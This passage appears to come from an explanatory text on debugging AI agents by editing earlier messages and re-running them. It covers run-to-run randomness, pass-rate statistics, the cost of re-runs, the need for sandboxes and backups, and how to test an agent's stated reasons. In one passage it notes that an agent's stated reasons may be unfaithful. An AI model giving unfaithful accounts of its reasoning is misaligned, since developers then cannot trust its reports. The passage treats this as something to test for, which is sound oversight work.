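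One re-run can't show that the edit caused the change, because the result might have changed without it. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from a range of likely ones, so two runs from the same point can diverge. Even a model set to always choose the most likely text can get different results from a web search or a slow server. The chance of a difference grows with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps has a 95 per cent chance of coming out the same way twice, all 20 will match only about 36 per cent of the time.

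The developer therefore has to repeat the unedited run as well. If it passes 4 times out of 10 and the edited version passes 8 times out of 10, the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17). Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes a little over 20 runs of each version. Trying ten different edits once each creates a multiple comparisons problem, because at a pass rate of 40 per cent at least one will almost certainly seem to work even if none of them helps.

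Starting from step 30 cuts each re-run from 40 steps to 10. Even so, 22 runs of both versions take 440 steps, 11 times the length of the original run. Without automatic tests to score the results, someone has to read all 44. Returning to an earlier message also doesn't restore a deleted file or recall a sent email, so the developer needs a saved copy of everything the agent can alter and a safe place to run the agent.

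Reading the agent's stated reasons takes a minute or two and often helps the developer decide where to look. The reasons may be unfaithful, but the developer can test them by re-running the agent with altered inputs, much as changing the lactate value can test a sepsis system's rationale. If the agent cites a warning in a log, the developer can delete the warning and see whether the agent still makes the same choice over several runs. The developers who treated a plan as a record of the work could test that belief by changing one item in the plan and seeing whether the code changes with it.

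A re-run shows what follows from an edit, but the agent might never have written the edited message. The agent may then behave oddly because its history no longer makes sense, and the developer could mistake this for an effect of the change itself. Small edits reduce this risk, as does replacing a message with one that the agent produced in another run.
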